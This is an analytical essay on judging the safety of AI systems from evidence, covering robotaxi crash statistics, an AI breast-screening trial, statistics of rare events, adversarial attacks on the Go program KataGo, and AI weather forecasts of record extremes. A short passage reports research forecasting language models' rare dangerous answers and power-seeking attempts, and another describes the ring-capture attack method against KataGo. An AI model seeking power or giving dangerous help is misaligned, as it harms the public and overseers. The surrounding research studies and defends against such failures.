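IIHS's human rate for Austin is a better baseline, since it counts vehicles and excludes freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have had 2.8 police-reported crashes in 800,000 miles. If only 22% of Tesla's 14 crashes were serious enough to report, the share that Teoh and colleagues found across the industry, Tesla had about 3, which roughly matches the human rate. If all 14 were serious enough, Tesla's rate was five times the human rate. The true number is probably in between, because Tesla's service began after regulators had dropped many trivial incidents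 from the reporting rules. Tesla withholds the descriptions of its crashes, so outsiders can't narrow the range. Humans also supervised the cars in at least the early months of the service, so we can't tell from the record how the cars would do alone.

Tesla also reports that the driver-assistance system in its customers' cars, which requires a person to watch the road, is about seven times safer than the average driver. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) objects that the average includes many older cars with no safety technology. The figure also measures the person and the system together, so it isn't evidence that the system could drive safely by itself.

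### Other companies' cars

A council deciding on another company's cars can't assume they are as safe as Waymo's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes of all severities in San Francisco. Uber's human drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1. Cruise, which held permits from the same state, had 58.6 in its pilot service and 63.9 after it began full driverless service. The Cruise figures come from fewer than 50 crashes, and companies may report minor crashes more reliably than Uber drivers do. But that difference in reporting can't explain why Cruise's rate was about four times Waymo's.

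Driving software not prepared for commercial service can be far worse than human drivers. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

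Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most of the companies now carrying passengers. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage. Understanding AI found five injury crashes at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and two at May Mobility, which runs small services in several cities, over the same seven months. In one of the May Mobility crashes, a safety driver fell asleep with a hand on the wheel, which kept the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant. Without mileage, these counts can't show whether either company's cars are safer than human drivers. Apollo Go, the Baidu service whose cars stalled in Wuhan, says it has driven more than 118 million miles without a driver, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. The good evidence that a machine drives more safely than the average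 person therefore comes only from Waymo, in a handful of American cities.

### A randomized trial in breast screening

Waymo's evidence lacks random assignment, and no choice of baseline can make up for that. A ride-hailing company that used both machines and human drivers could fill this gap by assigning trips at random. At Waymo's reported rates, 10 million miles in each group would produce about 38 injury crashes with human drivers and 7 with machines, which would be enough to establish which group has the lower injury crash rate on those streets.

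Medicine already has a trial of this kind, called MASAI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual system, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Because assignment was random, the two groups differed only by chance at the start, so there is no need to argue about which women to compare. The researchers also fixed the main outcome and the standard for success in advance.

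The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10 and one read the rest, and the software helped them spot possible cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the usual system, and did 44% less reading. False positives hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives interim figures for the first 80,033 women, in which 1.5% of each group had a false positive, and doctors called back 2.2% of women with AI support and 2.0% without.

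The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one, after screening has failed to detect them. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, with an uncertainty range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand that the AI group would pass if they could rule out a 20% increase, so it passed narrowly. A difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez called it a clinically relevant improvement in comments for Science Media Centre Spain, and it would be if it were real. On this outcome, the trial shows that AI support is not much worse than the usual system, but not whether it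 is better.

The evidence of improvement is stronger for *sensitivity*, the share of all cancers that screening catches. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But sensitivity rises whenever radiologists find more cancers, even if no woman is spared an interval cancer. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000 women, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 at screening would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%, so most of the gain comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Some of those may have grown too slowly to ever cause harm. The European panel thinks most were worth finding, because they were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Two years of follow-up is too short to confirm this, and the trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

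As with Waymo, the result may not hold in other settings. Miranda Gómez points out that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists.

MASAI also didn't test AI alone, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Better software will not necessarily make that radiologist unnecessary soon. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version was better at recognizing the cancers that screening had caught, giving the highest score to 93.5% of them, up from 87.1%. It was no better at recognizing interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, giving the highest score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

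## What a clean record can and cannot show about rare disasters

The Swedish breast-screening trial enrolled more than 100,000 women and still did not measure whether AI support prevents deaths. Waymo has driven 271 million miles and says this is too few to compare deaths. A council worried about a catastrophe that has never happened has even less evidence.

A record without the event does limit how common the event can be. Suppose it happens at a constant rate λ, each time independently of the last. The probability of seeing none over an exposure T is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT equals ln(20), or about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

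ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

If 3,000 patients take a new drug and none of them has liver failure, we can exclude a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, because at any higher rate a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, since the limit is roughly three divided by the number of patients. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). If ten million people then take the drug, up to 10,000 of them could still have liver failure without exceeding that limit.

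In the worked example, the new technology is safer as long as p, the yearly chance of a catastrophe, is below 1.6%. If p were 1.6%, the probability of n clean years would be (1 − 0.016)ⁿ, which falls to 5% after about 186 years. By the same 5% standard, ten clean years rule out only values of p above 26%. Twenty countries using the technology could collect 186 years of experience in a little over nine years, but only if their catastrophes were independent. If they all ran the same software, their records would be much weaker evidence.

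### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the time, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

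It takes far more driving to show that the cars are better. The table gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that a fleet kills fewer people than human drivers do. The 11 billion figure is Kalra and Paddock's, and the other two come from a similar calculation using the same human death rate.

| True reduction in deaths | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 billion |
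| 50% | 1.8 billion |
| 20% | 11 billion |

Kalra and Paddock concluded, in an abstract that Schneier quotes, that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before they release the cars. That still seems right, because Waymo collected most of its miles while carrying passengers, which exposed the public to the risk before the evidence was complete. But a commercial service collects miles much faster than a test fleet. *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, which Koopman wrote when the company gave 50,000 rides a week, estimated that Waymo would need 300 million miles without a death to match the average human driver, which would take about 20 years. In the first half of 2026 Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month, a pace that would cover that distance in about a year and a half.

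Those miles have included fatal crashes, though. On January 19, 2025, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a speeding SUV ran into the cars behind it and killed one person, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. In September 2025, a motorcycle hit the back of a Waymo that was entering a parking lot, and another car then struck and killed the rider, Understanding AI also reports. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). There may be other fatal crashes that drew less attention.

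The first two of these fall within Waymo's 271 million miles. The Argument estimates that an average American vehicle is in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, so human drivers would average 4.8 such crashes over the same distance. A fleet no safer than people would have two or fewer about 14% of the time, so the record is some evidence that Waymo is safer, but it isn't conclusive. A third crash would weaken that evidence, because such a fleet would have three or fewer about 29% of the time.

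Waymo has published human rates for fatal crashes in advance and plans to report its own rate separately once it has driven enough to detect a difference. This is good practice because a company that sets its benchmark early can't choose a more flattering one later. Koopman told Zipper that a clear comparison would take around 2 billion miles, which is close to the figure in the table for a fleet that halves deaths. At the pace of early 2026, Waymo would reach that total in about eight and a half years, or sooner if its fleet keeps growing.

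### Three ways to count the same two crashes

In January 2026 two writers disagreed about what the first two deaths meant. Waymo's published total was then 127 million miles. Zipper's article reported a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who divided the miles by the deaths and got one for every 63.5 million miles. Average American drivers go about 80 million miles per death, so Waymo's cars looked more dangerous. (The article first gave a much higher figure for human drivers, and Bloomberg corrected it two weeks later.)

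The Argument replied that the calculation compares two different measures. The human figure is miles driven per death, while the Waymo figure is in effect miles driven per fatal crash involving a Waymo. This makes Waymo look worse because many fatal crashes involve more than one vehicle. The same mistake inflated Tesla's crash rate in the comparisons described earlier.

One way to correct it is to count involvement in fatal crashes for both Waymo and human drivers. Another, which Koopman prefers, is to divide each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. Koopman counted seven vehicles in the San Francisco crash and three in the motorcyclist's crash, so Waymo's share was 1/7 + 1/3, or just under half a death.

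| Method | Waymo, miles per event | Human drivers, miles per event | Waymo's rate compared with theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raifman's calculation | 63.5 million | 80 million | 26% higher |
| Involvement in fatal crashes | 63.5 million | 56 million | 12% lower |
| Shares of each death | 270 million | 80 million | 70% lower |

Koopman's method has the advantage that everyone's shares add up to the actual number of deaths. Oddly, though, a Waymo's share of the blame in a pileup shrinks as more cars join it, whatever the Waymo did. None of the three methods takes into account who caused the crash, and Waymo seems to have caused neither crash. If a council counted only deaths that the car caused, Waymo would have a clean record over 271 million miles, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. Human drivers kill people at about that rate, so even this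 generous count barely shows that the cars are no worse.

The Argument was right about the arithmetic and agreed that deaths are too few to support a conclusion. It also caught an overstatement by Zipper, who had gone on to say that nobody knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash. Although deaths are scarce, there are plenty of crashes to count. Zipper was reasonably cautious about whether the cars kill fewer people, but the number of deaths isn't the only evidence on that question.

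### Injuries as a guide to deaths

A *surrogate outcome* is a more frequent event that researchers measure in place of a rarer one. The Argument thinks the large reductions in injuries and airbag deployments are good enough reason to expect fewer deaths. Whether they are depends on the second factor in this equation:

deaths per mile = injury crashes per mile × deaths per injury crash

Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They would therefore be equally deadly only if each of their injury crashes were about 5.6 times as likely to kill someone as a human driver's.

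Some factors could make robotaxi crashes deadlier than those of human drivers. Henry Liu, who leads a transport research center at the University of Michigan, suspects that robotaxi passengers are less likely to wear seat belts, even though Waymo requires them. Liu also notes that the cars have driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Crashes there are less deadly than on freeways, so we can't infer much from the figures for city streets about how many people the cars would kill at 65 mph. But the cars don't drive drunk and rarely speed, and most of the crashes they still have involve someone hitting them from behind, all of which should make their crashes less deadly. Their crashes seem unlikely to be more than five times as deadly as those of human drivers on city streets, so The Argument's bet is a good one there.

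Waymo puts deaths and serious injuries in one category, where it reports 3 crashes against an estimated 58 for human drivers. A council should therefore not read "95% fewer serious crashes" as "95% fewer deaths". Combining the two is sensible, because a technology that turned serious injuries into deaths would look safer if one counted only the injuries. By Waymo's definition, both of the deaths just described should be among its 3 crashes, while The Argument estimates that only about 5 of the 58 human crashes would be fatal. Three crashes are too few to establish a ratio, though, and a car waiting at a red light can do little about a speeding SUV.

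In a well-known medical case, a surrogate measure improved while deaths rose. Heart-attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs that suppress those beats. Researchers then randomly assigned about 1,500 patients to a placebo or to one of two such drugs, encainide and flecainide. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats but killed some patients, probably by causing more dangerous disturbances of the heart's rhythm.

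So a surrogate is a sound guide only when the new system kills people in the same way as the old one, though less often. Injury crashes are a good surrogate for ordinary road deaths, because nearly all of those deaths start with a familiar kind of crash. But they are a poor guide to the risk of a faulty update that reaches every car at once, since cars could go for years with very few injuries before such an update.

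Waymo's simulations have a similar limit. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but a set of those crashes can't include one that only a machine would cause. Liu told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which a self-driving car crashes or has to hand over control are routine for humans.

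### What to believe after ten clean years

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the true rate, but not the probability that the rate lies below it. Calculating that probability requires a *prior*, an opinion about how probable each possible rate is before seeing the record. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each rate by the probability of the record at that rate, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

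The committee was evenly split between p = 0.1% and p = 5%. Ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of 99% at the low value and 60% at the high one. After that record, the committee should lower its probability for the high value from 50% to 38%, which lowers its average p from 2.55% to 1.95%. That is still above the break-even point of 1.6%, so the old technology has the lower expected harm. After 17 clean years the average drops below 1.6% and the committee should switch. Excluding a p of 1.6% with 95% confidence would take 186 clean years, so a committee that minimises expected harm can act on much weaker evidence than a scientist would want.

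But the result depends on the prior, and the record may not show which prior is better. Suppose an engineer is sure that p is 2%. An inspector thinks there is an 80% chance that the design is sound, with p = 0.1%, and a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw, with p = 19%. The inspector starts out more worried, with an average p of 3.9%. Ten clean years then pass, which each had considered 82% likely.

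The engineer still expects the new technology to kill 120 people a year. The inspector now thinks there is only a 3% chance that the hidden flaw exists, because it would probably have shown up by now. That lowers the inspector's average p to 0.7%, which gives 53 deaths a year. The old technology kills 100, so they now disagree about which one is safer. The record can't settle the disagreement, because it was equally probable on both views. They would do better to look for the flaw than to wait for another clean decade, which would favour the inspector's view only slightly, since its probability is 96% on that view and 82% on the engineer's.

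One might hope to avoid this by starting from no opinion at all and treating every rate as equally likely. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini showed where that leads. After a time T without failure, the probability of getting through a further time t without one is

T/(T + t)

Under a prior that treats all failure rates alike, a machine that has run perfectly for one year has only a one in two chance of a second perfect year, and a 1 in 11 chance of ten more. Few people would accept these odds for a well-designed machine, so the prior is not neutral. It gives a great deal of weight to high failure rates from the start.

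### Where testing runs out

Aircraft designers faced this problem long before driverless cars carried paying passengers. A common target for systems whose failure would destroy an airliner is less than one failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running nonstop would take about 342 years. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, stated the conclusion in the title of their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

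Butler and Finelli also pointed out that an engineer can't avoid extensive testing by having several teams write the same program separately, testing each version to a modest standard and multiplying the failure probabilities together. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, as with the safety valves in the factory hall, and proving independence at such low rates would take just as much testing.

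Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian analysis. A feasible test can leave someone confident that a system fails once in a billion hours only if they were nearly that confident beforehand. The confidence has to come from other sources, such as a simple design, a mathematical proof about the code or long experience with similar systems. It is hard to get for learned systems, which are seldom simple and whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of trained numbers that engineers can't check line by line.

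Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed *conservative Bayesian inference* to use such background confidence without inventing a complete prior. An assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to road tests of driverless cars.

Suppose the council's experts will say only that they are 90% sure p is no more than 0.1%. To calculate how confident the council can be that p is below 1.6%, we use the least favourable prior consistent with that judgment. It puts the 90% at exactly 0.1%, the value in the experts' range that makes clean years least likely. It puts the other 10% just above 1.6%, where clean years are the weakest evidence against it. Ten clean years then raise the council's confidence from 90% to only 91%, and reaching 95% takes about 50 years. That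 is far fewer than 186, but most of the confidence comes from the experts' judgment.

Comparing expected deaths can lead to a different decision. Before there is any record, the worst case consistent with the experts' statement is a 10% chance that catastrophe is certain every year, which makes the average p about 10%. Ten clean years make such extreme values nearly impossible, though they are only weak evidence against a small p. The highest average p consistent with both the experts' statement and the record is then about 0.5%, well below the break-even point. So a council that trusts its experts' 90% could adopt the technology after a few clean years based on expected deaths, while a council that insists on 95% confidence would wait for half a century. Both should check how often experts who say they are 90% sure turn out to be right.

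### New software and old miles

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same while the record grows. Waymo's system changes, and the company pools the miles from all its software releases. It points out that researchers who study automatic braking also combine different manufacturers' systems, and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. Pooling is reasonable for Waymo's purpose, which is to estimate the effect its cars have had so far, but more doubtful for predicting how next month's version will behave. Liu questions whether it makes sense to compare the combined record of versions 1.0 to 3.0 with that of human drivers.

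If Koopman's proposal to restart the count after each major update were applied every month, each version would have about 17 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars, at their usual rate, about 11. If an update doubled the cars' injury rate, Waymo could probably tell within a month or so. But even if no one died in those 17 million miles, the upper bound on the version's death rate would be about 18 per 100 million miles, 16 times Kalra and Paddock's human rate. A month's driving would therefore show almost nothing about whether a new version kills people in some new way.

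Starting from zero is too strict when an update changes only a little. Suppose the old record supports some safety bound with 95% confidence, and engineers are 99% sure that an update hasn't made the car worse. The council can then be at least 94% confident that the new version meets the bound. After twenty such updates, that minimum falls to 75%. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of problem in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One*. These figures depend on how well the engineers can judge their own updates. The August 2025 release that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses had presumably passed the company's checks.

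When the feared event is a disastrous update, the right measure of exposure is releases, not miles, because each release is one chance to introduce the fault, however far the cars then drive. A company that has made 100 releases without a disaster can claim only that the chance per release is below about 3%. At twelve releases a year, that still allows up to a 31% chance of a disaster each year. A larger fleet collects miles faster but not releases, and each release puts more people at risk. A company can reduce the danger by sending every update to a few cars first, so that some faults cause small accidents instead of disasters.

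### When the safety argument is wrong

Since testing can't establish very low probabilities, people rely on arguments. An engineer may calculate from the design that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance of happening. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), the philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg pointed out that this is only the probability if the argument is sound. The full probability is

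P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 arguments of this kind contains a serious mistake, and that the chance of disaster in those cases is 1 in 1,000. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times larger than the engineer's result. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg were considering arguments that particle accelerators could not destroy the Earth. Serious mistakes do happen in scientific calculations. In 1954 American physicists expected their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

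In the worked example, suppose the manufacturer concludes in its safety case that p is 0.01%. The council thinks there is a 10% chance that the case is flawed, and that p would be 5% if it were. Its overall p should then be about 0.51%, of which 0.50 percentage points come from the possibility of a flaw. This is below 1.6%, so the council should accept the technology on expected harm. It should reject the technology on that basis only if it thinks the chance of a flaw is more than about 32%.

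If the manufacturer does more work and lowers its own figure tenfold, to 0.001%, the council's estimate falls only from 0.51% to 0.50%. But if an outside team reaches the same conclusion by a different method, and also has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%, and the council's estimate drops to 0.06%. This holds only if the second team is independent. If it borrowed the manufacturer's simulator, it could repeat the same mistake.

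The weak point in this reasoning is the probability assumed for a disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A bad proof that a bridge is safe doesn't make the bridge more likely to fall. Someone who finds a flaw should return to the probability they would have given without the argument, which is far below 5% for most proposed disasters. Otherwise, one could make any activity look dangerous by doubting the arguments for its safety. The formula is most useful when a manufacturer quotes a tiny probability of disaster for a kind of machine with little history, because the council then has little other evidence that the machine is safe.

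### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Another approach is to measure how close a system comes to failing. *Extreme-value theory* is the mathematics of the largest values in big samples. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of yearly peaks, because higher peaks usually become rarer in a regular way. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) tried a similar approach at intersections, estimating how often cars collide from how narrowly they miss each other.

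Driverless cars record their near misses in great detail, so analyzing those records could tell a council more than another clean month would. Outsiders can't do that analysis, though. One reader of The Argument's article complained that Waymo publishes no figures on how often its cars need remote help. Those figures matter more for predicting Waymo's future record than for judging its past one.

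*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) applies extreme-value theory to language models. A company may test a model on a few thousand prompts and then receive billions from the public. If it asks each test prompt once and sees no dangerous answer, it can only use the rule of three to bound the risk. The researchers instead estimated, for each prompt, the probability that the model would give a dangerous answer, which can be measurable even when it is one in a million. They then looked at how the highest probabilities grew as they added prompts, and extended the trend to much larger numbers of prompts.

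As an invented example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one in a million chance of producing instructions for a poison, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The method converts each probability q into the score −ln(−ln q), which tends to rise by the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts has about a 1 in 500 chance, and the riskiest of a million about 1 in 15. A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no such instructions.

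The researchers checked their forecasts against larger samples and found that they could predict the emergence of several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, across up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. This improves on counting failures because it gets information from tests that the model passed. But if the test has a thousand prompts, the forecast reaches only a million, and the public may send a billion. The forecast also assumes that the public's prompts resemble the test prompts, whereas people who want the poison will search for wording that works. And someone has to name a behaviour before anyone can measure its probability, so a council can't use the method to anticipate a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

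## Whether a system can be better on average and worse in the tail

Researchers can find failures that nobody has thought of by searching for them. They did this with KataGo, a free program that learned the board game Go mainly by playing against itself and plays it far better than any person. Go players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, yet most amateurs can beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Human experts learned the same method and beat several leading programs without a computer's help. When KataGo examined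 ten million positions before each move, the attacker still won 72% of the time. Ordinary games would not reveal this weakness, because good players have no reason to play that way.

KataGo's developer then added positions from the attack to its training, and the new version stopped losing to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retrained the attacker and raised its win rate from 0% to 92%. They also trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender, beat the final defender in 81% of games. Replacing KataGo's neural network with one of a different design didn't stop the ring attack either.

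The defenses did make attacks harder. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page that accompanies the research, reports that the attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender examined eight times as many positions per move. But another attacker won 42% of its games against the same defender, even when the defender looked much further ahead than that.

How much this should worry a council depends on whether anyone is trying to make the machine fail. Someone who plays KataGo for fun will probably never discover the ring attack, so it hardly affects how often KataGo loses in ordinary play, but an attacker can use it in every game. People have blind spots too, but nobody can practice against an unchanging copy of a person, and people who fall for a trick usually learn to recognize it. KataGo keeps losing in the same way until somebody retrains it. For driverless cars, the Go results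 are strong grounds for concern about sabotage but weaker evidence about accidents.

### Weather beyond the record

Weather forecasting is a better guide to accidents because its hard cases occur naturally and aren't designed to fool the forecaster. Traditional models use the laws of physics to calculate how the air will move, and those laws still hold on record-breaking days. AI models learn from decades of past weather, which contain no examples more extreme than the existing record.

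Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three AI models with the leading European physics-based model. The AI models were mostly more accurate across all the weather of 2020. The researchers then looked only at cases that broke a local monthly record from 1979 to 2017, including about 163,000 cases of record heat. They counted each place and time separately, so one heatwave supplies many cases. For these record-breaking cases, the physics-based model was more accurate for heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast range. The AI models tended to forecast record heat as too cool and record cold as too warm, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the record by more.

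Part of this gap may arise because the developers trained the AI models to minimize squared error, and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a city has a 20% chance of reaching 42°C tomorrow and an 80% chance of reaching 37°C. Even a forecaster who knows these odds would minimize expected squared error by forecasting 38°C. The physics-based model simulates one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes forecast the full 42°C.

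A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts covering a range of outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two newer AI ensembles with the European physics-based ensemble for 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39% to 45% of the heat records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts. For WeatherNext 2, a Google model, the figure was 9% to 17%. WeatherNext 2 predicted records about as often as they happened, so it did not avoid misses by predicting extreme heat all the time. When London broke its record at midday on July 19, 2022, the temperature was above every physics-based forecast made 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles gave such heat a substantial probability.

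The advantage was smaller at individual weather stations, where about half of the records were hotter than every AI forecast and 62% to 63% were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, looked further into the tail, using a score that penalizes both missed extremes and false alarms. For forecasts two days ahead, four AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based one at the level of the old heat record, and 55% to 62% better at a level far beyond it. Most of the improvement at the higher level came from fewer false alarms. The heat reached that level in only 28 cases, and in those WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ones. The 28 cases may come from a few heatwaves, so they are weak evidence either way. Still, a city that mainly wants warning of the very worst heat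 can't rely on the overall score.

The results for wind are less favorable to AI. Ten days ahead, two of the four AI ensembles lost their advantage on the most extreme wind records, and a third, which was deliberately small, did worse than the physics-based ensemble at every forecast range. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the system behind WeatherNext 2 forecast a tropical cyclone's position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but underestimated the strongest winds by more. Officials planning an evacuation need to know both where a storm will go and how strong it will be.

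Newer models appear to have closed the gap for record heat and mostly for record cold, but not for the strongest winds. The rankings also depend on which reconstruction of past weather the researchers treat as the truth, so small differences mean little. A learned system can improve in the tail when its developers aim for that, but average accuracy alone would not have shown which models had improved there.

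### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers wrote the questions in groups of four close variants and also estimated how often a model would answer every variant in a group correctly on all four tries. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure.

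A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random would get all 16 answers right 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is higher because the mistakes cluster on particular questions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on one try and 97.9% when one right answer in four tries was enough. Asking it again is therefore almost useless for catching its mistakes.

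Individual human raters got 91% right on the original question from each group, so the best models do better on average than one person. Nobody asked the raters to answer 16 times, so we don't know whether people are more consistent. The exam also includes only questions that at least one model got wrong during development, so it shows where models are weak but doesn't measure how often they fail in ordinary use.

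Asking a different company's model might not help much either. Learned systems often fail on the same inputs, which makes a second one a worse backup than its error rate suggests. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three. The Go attack also worked on other teams' programs, and Zhang and colleagues found that the AI weather models tended to go wrong on the same records.

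### What correlation does to a fleet

The cars in one fleet have even more in common, since they run the same software and rely on the same staff. Suppose a fleet has N cars, and each has a probability p of failing on a given day. (This p is not the yearly chance of a catastrophe in the worked example.) Let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two cars, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The expected number of failures per day is Np, whatever ρ is. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

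Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The term in brackets grows with the size of the fleet because each car's failure can be correlated with those of N − 1 others. For 3,000 cars with p = 0.001, the average is 3 failures a day whatever the value of ρ. The standard deviation is 1.7 if the failures are independent and rises to 9.6 if ρ is 0.01.

The standard deviation doesn't say what the worst day looks like, though. The table gives three fleets that all average 3 failures a day.

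| Shared cause | Failures on a normal day | Failures when it strikes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | – | 1.7 |
| Hits a tenth of the cars, once in 1,000 days | 2.7 | About 300 | 9.6 |
| Hits every car, once in 100,000 days | 3 | 3,000 | 9.6 |

If failures had no shared cause, a day with even 15 of them would occur about once in 4,000 years. The second fleet has a day with 300 failures about once every three years. The third has the same correlation as the second, but its disaster is ten times as large and occurs about once in 274 years.

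A regulator would have trouble telling these fleets apart, because the second has a 69% chance of going a whole year without its bad day, and during that year its failures would look independent. Correlated failures also don't average out as the fleet grows. With three million cars, the standard deviation is only about 2% of the average if failures are independent, but more than three times the average if ρ = 0.01, as it was with 3,000 cars.

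If each failure does the same harm however many others occur that day, correlation doesn't change expected harm. Correlation increases expected harm when many failures at once do more harm than the same number spread out, as when stalled cars block ambulances. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of failures in a day. Expected harm is then proportional to the variance plus the square of the mean, which is 12 for the independent fleet and 102 for the correlated ones, or 8.5 times as much for the same average number of failures.

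### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark at major intersections. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city.

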